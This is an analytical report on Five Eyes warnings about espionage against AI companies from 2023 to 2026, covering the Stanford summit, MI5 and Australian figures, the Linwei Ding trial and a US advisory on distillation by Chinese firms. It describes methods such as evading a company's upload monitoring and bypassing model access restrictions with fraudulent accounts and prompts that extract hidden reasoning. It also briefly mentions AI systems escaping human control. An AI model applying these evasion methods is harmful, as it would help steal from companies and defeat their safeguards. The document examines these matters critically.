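# Five Eyes warnings about espionage against AI companies and research

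## What the security chiefs said, from 2023 to 2026

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Each member has a security service that counters spying and other threats at home: the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), MI5, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) and the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS). In October 2023 the heads of all five services appeared in public together for the first time to warn companies and universities that the Chinese government was stealing their technology, including AI.

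An AI company holds several things that a foreign state might want. One is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weight files can run the model without having paid to train it. Another is its training methods, including the costly knowledge of which methods failed. Some companies also design their own chips, and most have collected or bought data that rivals lack. A hacker can take files, but staff know-how usually leaves with a person who changes jobs, often lawfully. A rival can also learn from a model without breaking into the company, by training its own model on the outputs. This is called distillation, and it was the subject of a US advisory in 2026.

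### Stanford, 17 October 2023

Two of the five chiefs had given a similar warning in July 2022, when Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, jointly addressed British business leaders. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *MI5, FBI chiefs warn over China in rare joint address* (2022), McCallum said that most of what was at risk from the Chinese Communist Party was the expertise and research of the people in the room, "not, so to speak, my stuff". Wray told them China was "set on stealing your technology, whatever it is that makes your industry tick".

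Wray invited the other four chiefs to Silicon Valley for the 2023 event. The purpose was to brief private-sector executives on states seeking their ideas and intellectual property, according to NZSIS's *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023). The public part was a conversation at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Its director, former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, asked the questions. Mike Burgess of ASIO, David Vigneault of CSIS and Andrew Hampton of NZSIS sat beside Wray and McCallum. The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023) reported that more than 450 people attended.

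The five security chiefs meet all the time, Wray said in the transcript published by the Hoover Institution (2023), but they had not done so on a public stage before. He said they were doing it now because the threat had reached a new scale: "there is no greater threat to innovation than the Chinese government". The location reflected his view that the weak spot was very small companies, where much of the innovation happens. Somewhere between "four guys in a garage" and a thriving business, a company's technology gets good enough to interest China, while its security is still roughly what it was in the garage.

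Burgess acknowledged that all nations spy and seek strategic advantage, but he said China's conduct went well beyond traditional espionage. He called it the "most sustained, scaled, and sophisticated theft of intellectual property and acquisition of expertise" in human history. He offered no figures, and it is hard to see what figures could support such a broad claim.

Burgess argued that theft does more harm when a state has the expertise to exploit what it steals, and that China acquires this expertise largely through open channels such as academic exchange, joint ventures and company purchases. His argument applies well to AI, because a rival can run a model with copied weights but needs people who know how it was made to build the next one. It also makes the line between legitimate and illegitimate conduct harder to draw than Burgess's opening suggested, because every ambitious technology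 economy hires researchers and buys companies. He said himself that China "has a right to innovate" and that Australia had benefited from its rise. He objected to the combination of lawful acquisition and theft, which a university or start-up that sees only the lawful part is unlikely to notice.

Wray also said that China combines several methods of espionage. He said it has a bigger hacking programme than "every other major nation combined", and that it sends traditional spies, recruits insiders in companies and research institutions, and uses "non-traditional collectors", people who gather information without being intelligence officers. It also uses investments and joint ventures that look innocuous, though a business partner can ask to see things that a stranger cannot. Taken literally, the comparison about hacking includes America's own programme, whose size is secret, so nobody outside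 government can test it.

Most of what Wray said about AI concerned its misuse. He called it an "amplifier for all sorts of misconduct" that was already making less skilled bad actors more capable and would soon make the most skilled more dangerous. His examples were finding software vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, composing more convincing phishing messages and imitating a child's voice in a fake kidnapping call. He spent one sentence on theft, saying that America leads the world in AI, so the Chinese are "keenly interested in stealing our AI". He then connected the two concerns, arguing that China, which had already stolen more personal and corporate data than any other state, could use AI to exploit it. Nobody on the stage mentioned model weights or described a specific theft from an AI company.

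McCallum said that MI5, which had long guarded government and military secrets and critical infrastructure, now also had to think about protecting raw research in universities, start-ups and small firms spun out of academic labs. He told people working at the cutting edge of technology that "geopolitics is certainly interested in you", whether or not they were interested in geopolitics. He told reporters that the states leading in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology "will have the power to shape all our futures", according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*.

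He was also the most explicit about how far protection should go. He said it would be a "false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5 ought to be, and crazy to close down the openness of universities. His example of a risk worth refusing was a doctoral student in advanced robotics sponsored by the People's Liberation Army, China's military. The five services published principles for innovators the same day that took a similar approach.

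Vigneault spoke about Chinese law and institutions. He said Beijing had passed legislation to "force any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to support its intelligence service. He didn't name the law, but he most likely meant the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Citizenship is a narrower category than origin. Vigneault's broader wording undercuts his own warning against stigmatising anyone. It also undercuts Wray's insistence, in the same conversation, that the threat was the Chinese government and the Communist Party, and that Chinese Americans were often its victims.

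Vigneault then described military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting civilian research to military use. He said that Xi Jinping personally chairs the commission responsible for it, and that the stated goal is for the Chinese military to surpass those of the West. He concluded that "everything that they're doing in our universities" feeds a system organised to find military applications. He inferred this from how the system is meant to work, and gave no evidence about where any particular project had ended up. His practical advice was more modest. He said Canada had new security guidelines for its research funders, and he thought it "probably not a good idea" for people tied to seven military-linked Chinese universities to work on cutting-edge technology in Canadian ones.

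The transcript attributes to Wray an answer about persuading investors on "Bay Street or Wall Street" to take warnings about China seriously, but the words are almost certainly Vigneault's. Rice had put the question to "David", Bay Street is Toronto's financial district, and the speaker describes a conversation with a Canadian executive. The Hoover Institution's own summary of the event also credits Vigneault with the same points. He said that it was "not enough to cry wolf" and that the services had to bring concrete examples. He cited a business leader who learned from CSIS that Russian drones used in Ukraine contained the company's components, which the company had not known. This was the most tangible case of leaking technology that anyone described that morning, although it concerned Russia and drone parts rather than China and AI.

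The five chiefs differed in how forcefully they spoke about China. Hampton named it on stage as one of several countries that spy on New Zealand. His service's notice about the summit mentions "bad actors" and "foreign states" but names no country.

### What the numbers count

The most widely repeated figure from the 2023 summit came from McCallum, who told the BBC that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in the UK online. In a July 2021 speech, which MI5 published as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), he had spoken of over 10,000 "disguised approaches from foreign spies" on professional networking sites.

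The earlier figure counts approaches, of which one person may receive several, while the later one counts people, so they don't show a doubling in two years. In 2021 McCallum meant foreign spies in general. He deliberately played down which states they worked for, though he named Russia, China and Iran as the main sources of what MI5 encountered. In 2023 he meant China alone. He gave no start date for either figure. Both figures cover attempts and don't show how many people replied or handed something over. Neither is specific to AI. The targets in 2021 were "regular people up and down the UK", among whom McCallum thought staff in high-tech businesses and scientific research were of special interest.

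MI5 could have found more approaches partly because it was looking harder. By 2021 it was running a campaign, Think Before You Link, to make people wary of strangers on networking sites, and people who have learned to spot an approach are more likely to report one. Outsiders cannot separate that effect from a real increase because MI5 published neither the cases nor how it counted them.

Later MI5 figures are broader still, covering surveillance of dissidents, arson and sabotage as well as espionage. In October 2025 McCallum said that the number of people under investigation for state threat activity had risen 35% in a year. *'A new era'* (Paton Walsh, 2025) adds that these people were in the UK, and that McCallum attributed the activity overwhelmingly to Russia, China and Iran together. In October 2026 McCallum said that MI5's state threats caseload had quadrupled over a decade. The summary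 at the head of *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) describes this as a fourfold increase in the threats themselves. That does not follow, because a caseload also depends on how many officers a service assigns to the work, and McCallum said in the same speech that MI5 now devotes more resources to state threats than it did in the Cold War.

Wray gave no count of FBI investigations in the Stanford conversation. He relied on comparisons ("by orders of magnitude", "the likes of which we've never seen"), and any figures behind them remain classified. ASIO has since tried to estimate the cost of espionage in Australia, which gives critics a calculation to examine.

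### Whether theft has dropped out of the message

Vigneault left CSIS in July 2024 and Wray left the FBI in January 2025. McCallum stayed, and his annual speeches are the best place to look for a change of emphasis because the speaker, occasion and scope are the same each time. The Stanford event is a poor baseline because its whole subject was protecting innovation.

McCallum devoted a substantial passage of the 2021 speech to theft. He described universities "having their discoveries stolen or copied" and businesses "hollowed out" by the loss of advantages they had spent years building. He said this was happening at scale and put jobs and public services at risk.

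McCallum said much less about this in October 2025. In the full text, published in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), only one of the four Chinese activities he listed was on the subject. It was "clandestine technology transfer", with a "steady stream of attempts to lure UK academic experts". He later briefly offered advice to people who invest in technology or have valuable intellectual property. Near the end he spoke at length about AI, but he did not say that anyone was trying to steal it. He talked about terrorists using AI for propaganda and weapons research, states using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks, and MI5 using it to search images and messages. He then discussed autonomous systems that might one day escape human control.

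The prosecution of two men accused of spying for Beijing had recently collapsed, and reporters asked McCallum that day whether Chinese state actors threatened national security. "Of course yes they do, every day", he answered, according to The New Arab's *MI5 chief says China a daily threat to UK's security*.

Press accounts of the October 2026 speech show the same balance even more strongly. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), a Reuters summary, describes AI as "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". It reports that would-be attackers have used AI to improve their reconnaissance, and that the greatest worry about misuse is that terrorists will develop biological weapons. It also presents AI itself as a risk. The speech's main announcement on AI was an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5,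 which brings together experts from a range of bodies to write assessments from all available sources and, in McCallum's words, to "separate the bluster from the realities". According to Khanna, the intelligence agencies are also working with the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to keep ahead of people who would misuse the technology.

Press coverage may underreport what the speeches said about theft, because stolen research makes a weaker headline than engineered pathogens. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) quotes one of McCallum's own summaries of the danger, which lists the impacts as "arson, sabotage, cyber-attacks, coercion, violence". Theft is not on the list, unless it comes under cyber-attacks. So in the annual speeches, at least, theft of technology has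 become less prominent since 2021, and AI has come to appear mainly as a weapon and a hazard.

The most likely reason is competition for space. Russian and Iranian plots in Britain had become violent in the meantime, and McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one", according to Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a republished CNN report. The report says he also accused China of espionage and referred to a warning MI5 had sent to academics two weeks earlier.

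By 2026 the warnings seem to have moved from speeches to more specific notices. In June, agencies from all five countries warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. On 30 September MI5 published an Espionage Alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which funds academic research. MI5 said the institute had very strong ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to its projects, on topics including AI, cybersecurity and covert communications. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that this was the first such alert MI5 had published independently.

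The September alert described something close to what Burgess had called the acquisition of expertise, with no theft or break-in at an AI company. MI5 complained that the research directly improved the ministry's technical capability for espionage. *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'* (Stan, 2026) explains that many of the academics had acted in good faith, and some may not have known who was paying. Under the National Security Act 2023, it is a crime to do something likely to give a foreign intelligence service material help in activities covered by the Act, if the person knows or ought reasonably to know that this is likely. Ignorance would be a weaker defence after the alert, because MI5 had made the institute's ties public and researchers could be expected to know about them.

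China rejects all of these allegations. Its embassy in London called the June warning "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander". It described the September allegations as "imaginary and purely fabricated", lodged a formal protest and urged British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation. The denials do not address the specific claims.

The alert names an institute, and academic papers list their authors and often their funders, so universities and journalists can look for the collaborations themselves. They cannot check the institute's link to the Ministry of State Security in the same way, and MI5 and the embassy disagree about whether it exists.

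## What cost estimates and court cases show

*The cost of espionage*, a report by the Australian Institute of Criminology, estimated that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year. ASIO commissioned the report, and Burgess released it in July 2025. The estimate covers spying by any foreign state on government, business and universities, so it is much broader than the warnings about AI.

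### How the A$12.5 billion adds up

The institute counted an act as espionage if someone took information or capabilities that the owner would not willingly have shared, and a foreign state was involved or benefited. It did not count theft between private companies. It also excluded lawful hiring and investment, which Burgess had described as a large part of China's method.

One of the total's two parts is the direct cost of known or probable incidents. For businesses, the researchers estimated how common incidents were in each industry and how often state-backed actors were responsible, then used those figures to estimate the cost. They valued stolen trade secrets by the profits that victims lost.

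| Direct cost, 2023–24 | Up to (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets and other intellectual property stolen from businesses by hacking | 1,901.0 |
| Other cyber incidents at medium and large businesses | 1,193.8 |
| Intellectual property stolen from government, non-profits and universities | 628.0 |
| Insiders at businesses | 324.8 |
| Insiders at public universities | 25.0 |
| Other cyber incidents at public universities | 14.5 |
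| Sum of these lines | 4,087.1 |

The remaining A$8.4 billion, about two thirds of the total, has no published breakdown. It covers cyber incidents at federal agencies and the cost of protection and response: the agencies that investigate spies, staff vetting, universities' checks on foreign partners, and a share of the country's cyber security spending. To calculate that share, the researchers took each sector's operating expenditure and used industry estimates of how much goes to information technology, and how much of that goes to cyber security. They then estimated how much of the cyber security spending to attribute to espionage.

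Outsiders cannot check that last proportion, because the institute withheld the details of its method, saying they rely on sensitive and classified data. The researchers acknowledge that most security measures address several threats at once, but argue that Australia would need most of them even if spies were the only threat. But a company that faced no foreign spies would also need most of its cyber security, since non-state actors, usually seeking money, carry out most detected attacks.

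Because the estimate counts protection as a cost, doubling government spending on catching spies would raise the measured cost of espionage, even if spies stole slightly less as a result. That spending is still a cost of espionage, but most of the A$12.5 billion doesn't measure how much spies took.

The institute's total excludes its estimates of losses that Australia may have prevented, such as A$5.9 billion from a week of sabotage across industries that depend on digital technology, or up to A$887 million in share value from the theft of one large listed company's trade secrets. These hypothetical losses add up to "tens of billions", but some are not losses in the ordinary sense. The largest, A$10.3 billion, is a fall in foreign investment, which would not make Australia poorer by the same amount.

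The study's summary has no cost line for AI. AI comes up in a quotation from Burgess, who expects it to help spies. McCallum has treated it in much the same way in recent speeches.

Older American estimates rest on less evidence. In 2014 the accounting firm PwC reasoned that trade secret theft probably did about as much damage as crimes like tax evasion and drug trafficking, and so put the loss at 1% to 3% of GDP. A US commission used the 1% figure to estimate a loss of US$180 billion for 2015. Reports by the security company McAfee and a Washington think tank put the American loss at US$10–12 billion a year. Those reports covered only cybercrime, which may explain some of the fifteenfold gap, but they were also based on the assumption that losses resembled those from other crimes. The Australian Institute of Criminology, which reviews these figures, did try to estimate the number of incidents.

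### Too high or too low?

Higginbottom, in *ASIO's $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn't add up*, objects that ASIO commissioned the study, supplied much of the data and then cited the result to defend its own budget. Higginbottom also criticises the assumption that known cases reflect the usual pattern of espionage, since the researchers themselves say that disrupted cases are a small fraction of the whole. This criticism is fair, because the cases ASIO knows about are the ones its methods are good at finding. The article's complaint about "speculative scenarios" is weaker, because the A$12.5 billion does not include them.

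Austin (2026), a specialist in China and cyber policy at the University of Technology Sydney, accepts the loss figures for the sake of argument and asks whether they are large. He adds A$2.5 billion for stolen intellectual property to A$0.3 billion for insiders, attributes the total to China, and compares it with Australia's GDP of A$2.7 trillion. He puts the share at just over 0.001%, but the correct figure is about 0.1%. He also treats the whole A$12.5 billion as the cost of protection, although it includes the losses.

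Austin also objects, independently of the arithmetic, that the study has no convincing case, such as a nationally important firm that went bankrupt after a theft. He concludes that companies should bear most of the responsibility for their own secrets, and that ASIO should concentrate on spying against the government and armed forces, where the harm may be impossible to price. That division is harder to apply to AI, because the same chips and models can serve both commercial and military customers.

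The Strategist's *Espionage costs Australia more than $12.5 billion a year*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, makes the opposite complaint, that the figure is too low. It points to ASIO's narrow definition of espionage and to costs that nobody can quantify, such as a compromise of the AUKUS defence pact with the United States and Britain. The researchers give similar reasons, noting that most espionage goes undetected, that lost strategic advantage has no price, and that some of the harm from thefts in 2023–24 will only appear years later.

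All of this makes it likely that the total harm exceeds what the institute counted. But it doesn't show that the total is at least A$12.5 billion, because every itemised loss is an "up to" figure, and adding upper estimates doesn't by itself give a minimum. The figure may well overstate the losses it covers and still understate the total because it leaves others out.

The study also depends on knowing which thefts served a foreign state. It lists this as a difficulty because, even when an insider has some link to a foreign government, it is hard to prove that the insider meant to help that government. American prosecutors faced this problem in the best documented case of AI theft so far.

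### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took trade secrets about the hardware and software that let a Google data centre train and run large AI models. The secrets covered Google's custom AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He was not accused of taking model weights.

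Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account, according to The Wire China's coverage of his trial. This removed the author identifiers and folder names that Google's monitoring software looked for. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said about 2,400 contained trade secrets.

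The uploads began in the month that Ding spoke by video to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which then offered to make him its chief technology officer. That August the chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's intranet, and whether any of it was confidential. Ding, who was still working for Google, replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. His distinction between theft and the lawful movement of expertise was fairly accurate, and it makes the security services' warnings hard to act on.

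Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, that autumn. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, took a 7% stake. At the incubator's investor day in November, he stood in front of a slide with a proposal to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform for Chinese conditions. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a think tank under a Chinese ministry. Around the same time, he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying he wanted to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

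Google missed most of this. In early December its security staff noticed 66 uploaded files and called Ding, who was in China. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Ding had left his badge with an intern, who swiped it at the office to make it look like he was there, and nobody compared the badge records with the location of his laptop. Later that month someone outside the company told Google about the investor day. Google cut off his access within about an hour and soon went to the FBI, whose agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

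Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts and added seven counts of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret. Trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen, and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

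Ding's lawyers argued before trial that the law could not apply to him because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, ruling that the law has "no requirement" of government sponsorship despite the word "espionage" in its title, according to Courthouse News. PYMNTS reports that he thought there was enough evidence that Ding meant to benefit state-linked bodies for the charges to proceed, but found the prosecutors' broader theory that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself "dubious".

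The jury had to decide what Ding intended. Prosecutors relied on the talent programme, the prospective customers and his pitch to investors. The defence replied that he had copied the notes for his own career and that nothing connected them to his business. "He never used them, he never transferred them", his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. A defence expert testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the documents. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

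The FBI celebrated the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, and one of its assistant directors said that Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government". That claim went further than the charge required, and the charge failed within seven months.

Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with state-linked bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Judge Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the same files to his own computer in December 2023, when the state-linked plans were well under way. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft. Fondo said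 prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences".

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld his seven theft convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone who did. By late 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". In *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, Miller (2026) quotes the judge calling the case a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

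On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

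The US government has continued to treat the case as a matter of national security. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities under a law aimed at foreign organisations involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists the four under Qiji Chuangtan, the Chinese name of MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing said it strongly opposed the sanctions.

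The case supports part of what the Five Eyes chiefs said at Stanford. An insider at a leading AI company copied valuable designs for about a year without being stopped, and Chinese investors and a state talent programme gave him reasons to take his skills to Beijing. The case does not support the idea that the Chinese state ordered the theft. The trial also produced no evidence that anyone in China received the files, which weakens the argument a security service might make that China gains from stolen technology whatever the thief's motive. Under the Australian study's definition, a theft like this one might not count as espionage.

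### The China Initiative and the profiling objection

Ding's prosecution followed the China Initiative, a programme the Justice Department began in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and related crimes linked to China. It led to a series of cases against US academics of Chinese origin. Most of the cases failed, according to The Wire China, and rights groups criticised them. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The case against Ding, a Google engineer, involved company files and a sales pitch in Beijing, which made it much more promising than the cases over academics' research.

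Critics of the China Initiative feared that investigators would suspect people because of their Chinese origin. At Stanford, a year after the programme ended, Wray answered that the threat came from the Chinese government, not from Chinese people. This is the right principle, but a prosecutor who has to prove that a defendant intended to benefit China will be tempted to fill gaps in the evidence with the defendant's background and patriotic remarks. Ding's prosecutors seem to have recognised this danger, as one of them told the jury that it was "not a crime to want to help China succeed".

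In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Law360 also reports that he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

His remark fits the espionage counts better than the theft counts. Google reported Ding because of a public presentation and a record of uploads, and an engineer who had pitched Google's designs to investors in London could have faced the same theft charges. The espionage charges depended on the link to China. A jury took only about three hours to convict Ding of them, and a judge threw out those convictions seven months later. That reversal is limited comfort to a scientist of Chinese origin with a lawful job offer from Beijing.

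### Why no confirmed theft of model weights proves little

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of international experts, found that no theft of model weights, the finished product of training, had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. Ding was convicted the following month, but he had taken designs for the machines that train AI models, not model weights.

How much this should reassure us depends on how likely a theft is to become public. If 20% of thefts would come to light within a few years, the absence of public reports should reduce the odds that one has happened by only 20%, compared with 90% if nine in ten would come to light. Nobody knows the true share, but there are several reasons to think it is low.

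Theft by copying is hard to notice because the original stays in place. Google records about six million uploads and downloads a day, yet it learned what Ding was doing from an outsider. Ding had promoted himself on a stage, whereas an intelligence service would keep quiet and could run a stolen model privately on its own computers. A company that discovered a theft might hide it to protect its reputation, a problem the Australian Institute of Criminology notes for espionage in general. A security service might also keep the theft secret to avoid revealing how it found out.

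There are, however, reasons to think that a Chinese theft of model weights would have become public. The weights of a leading model take up far more space than a folder of PDFs, so a company has a better chance of noticing when someone moves them. American officials have been eager to publicise AI theft, as their handling of the Ding case showed, and would have had a strong reason to announce a confirmed theft of weights by China.

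It is also possible that nobody has stolen model weights because easier methods work well enough. Without breaking into a data centre, Chinese companies can hire people who know how to train models, build on models with published weights, or use distillation to train their own models on the outputs of American ones.

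## The 2026 US advisory on copying AI models by distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. The agencies were the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They were far more specific about AI than Wray had been in 2023, when he devoted one sentence to China's interest in stealing it. But the conduct the agencies described involved no stolen files, and whether it counts as theft is disputed.

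### What a distiller gets

A company whose small model is bad at school mathematics can send thousands of problems to a stronger model, collect the worked solutions, and train the small model to produce similar text. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model published by Meta. At first the model solved under 1% of a set of grade-school word problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised this to 3.4%, while training on step-by-step solutions from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models raised it to between 52% and 55%.

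The gain was much smaller on harder, competition-style problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised the small model's score from 1% to 11%, and including the stronger models' working added at most five points. The starting scores are so low that some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to format its answers as expected.

Distillation is also an ordinary research technique. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics often distil commercial models in their research (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. A distiller gets only a collection of answers, not the entire model as it would by copying the weights,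 and still needs a model of its own, the chips to train it and engineers who know how.

### What the agencies alleged

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) puts the total at billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) over millions of requests since at least late 2024. It names the companies and the American models each had used. The table adds details about Z.AI from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

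| Company | Period | American models | What it wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | V3 and R1 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Step 4 model |
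| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Step-by-step reasoning |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and other American companies also restrict access by region. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies got around these restrictions through resellers, cloud platforms and services that pass requests on to many models. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Some of their prompts were meant to make a model write out its reasoning, which the American companies usually hide because it is good training material.

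No agency from the other four Five Eyes countries appears to have endorsed the advisory. The NSA's announcement lists only the three American agencies as issuers, whereas agencies from all five countries have co-signed some earlier advisories, including one in 2024 on Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure. The most detailed official accusation about the copying of AI is therefore an American position rather than a Five Eyes one. This doesn't imply that the other four countries disagree, since every company whose models the agencies listed is American.

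### What evidence there is

Most of the public evidence comes from the American AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three of the six companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

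Anthropic explained in general terms how it identified the companies. It matched internet addresses and payment methods across accounts, and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. In Moonshot's case, data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Still, three rival American companies reported the same kind of activity, and Toner said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models.

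The agencies say less about how they know this. They list models and abilities for each company, but give no account records or dates of particular requests. Some of their details match Anthropic's, such as MiniMax redirecting traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If the agencies got those details from Anthropic, the match is not independent confirmation.

The lists contain some odd entries. The agencies allege that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on data it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 from twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model existed. The agencies may have meant the updated versions released later in 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September, after the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes both Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and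 "Nano Banana", a nickname for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These slips don't refute the main allegation, but they suggest that nobody familiar with the models checked the lists.

The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a similar accusation in June. Lambert disputes this in *How distillation is used today*, saying Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3 because of the timing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in June, after the US government put it under export controls. Moonshot may have collected the data too late for it to matter much, or the agencies may have seen logs that Lambert has not.

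Outsiders cannot settle such questions by examining the finished models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a test for whether one model was trained on another's outputs. Its results for QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, raised the possibility that Alibaba had used outputs from DeepSeek's R1, another Chinese model. The paper calls this a preliminary exploration, because real models may have learned from several others, which may themselves have learned from one another.

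### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 80%. Saying that the government was aware is a much weaker claim than saying it directed or supported the companies, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that it did either.

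By September 2026 the Chinese government could have learned of the campaigns from the news. Anthropic had named three of the companies in February, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that an April White House memo by Kratsios accused actors in China of similar campaigns. The claim about the government's knowledge matters only if it means that officials knew earlier and let the companies continue, which the agencies do not say.

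There is better evidence that the Chinese state is interested in the technique. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes published Chinese research on distilling the reasoning of leading models, including methods designed to avoid detection. Researchers connected to the military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences did much of this work. This suggests that the state would welcome the results of the companies' campaigns, but not that it ordered them.

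### Is distillation the core of these companies' strategy?

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "not a supplement" to the six companies' model development but "the critical core of it". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large campaign only shows that a company put in a lot of effort, which doesn't establish how much it gained.

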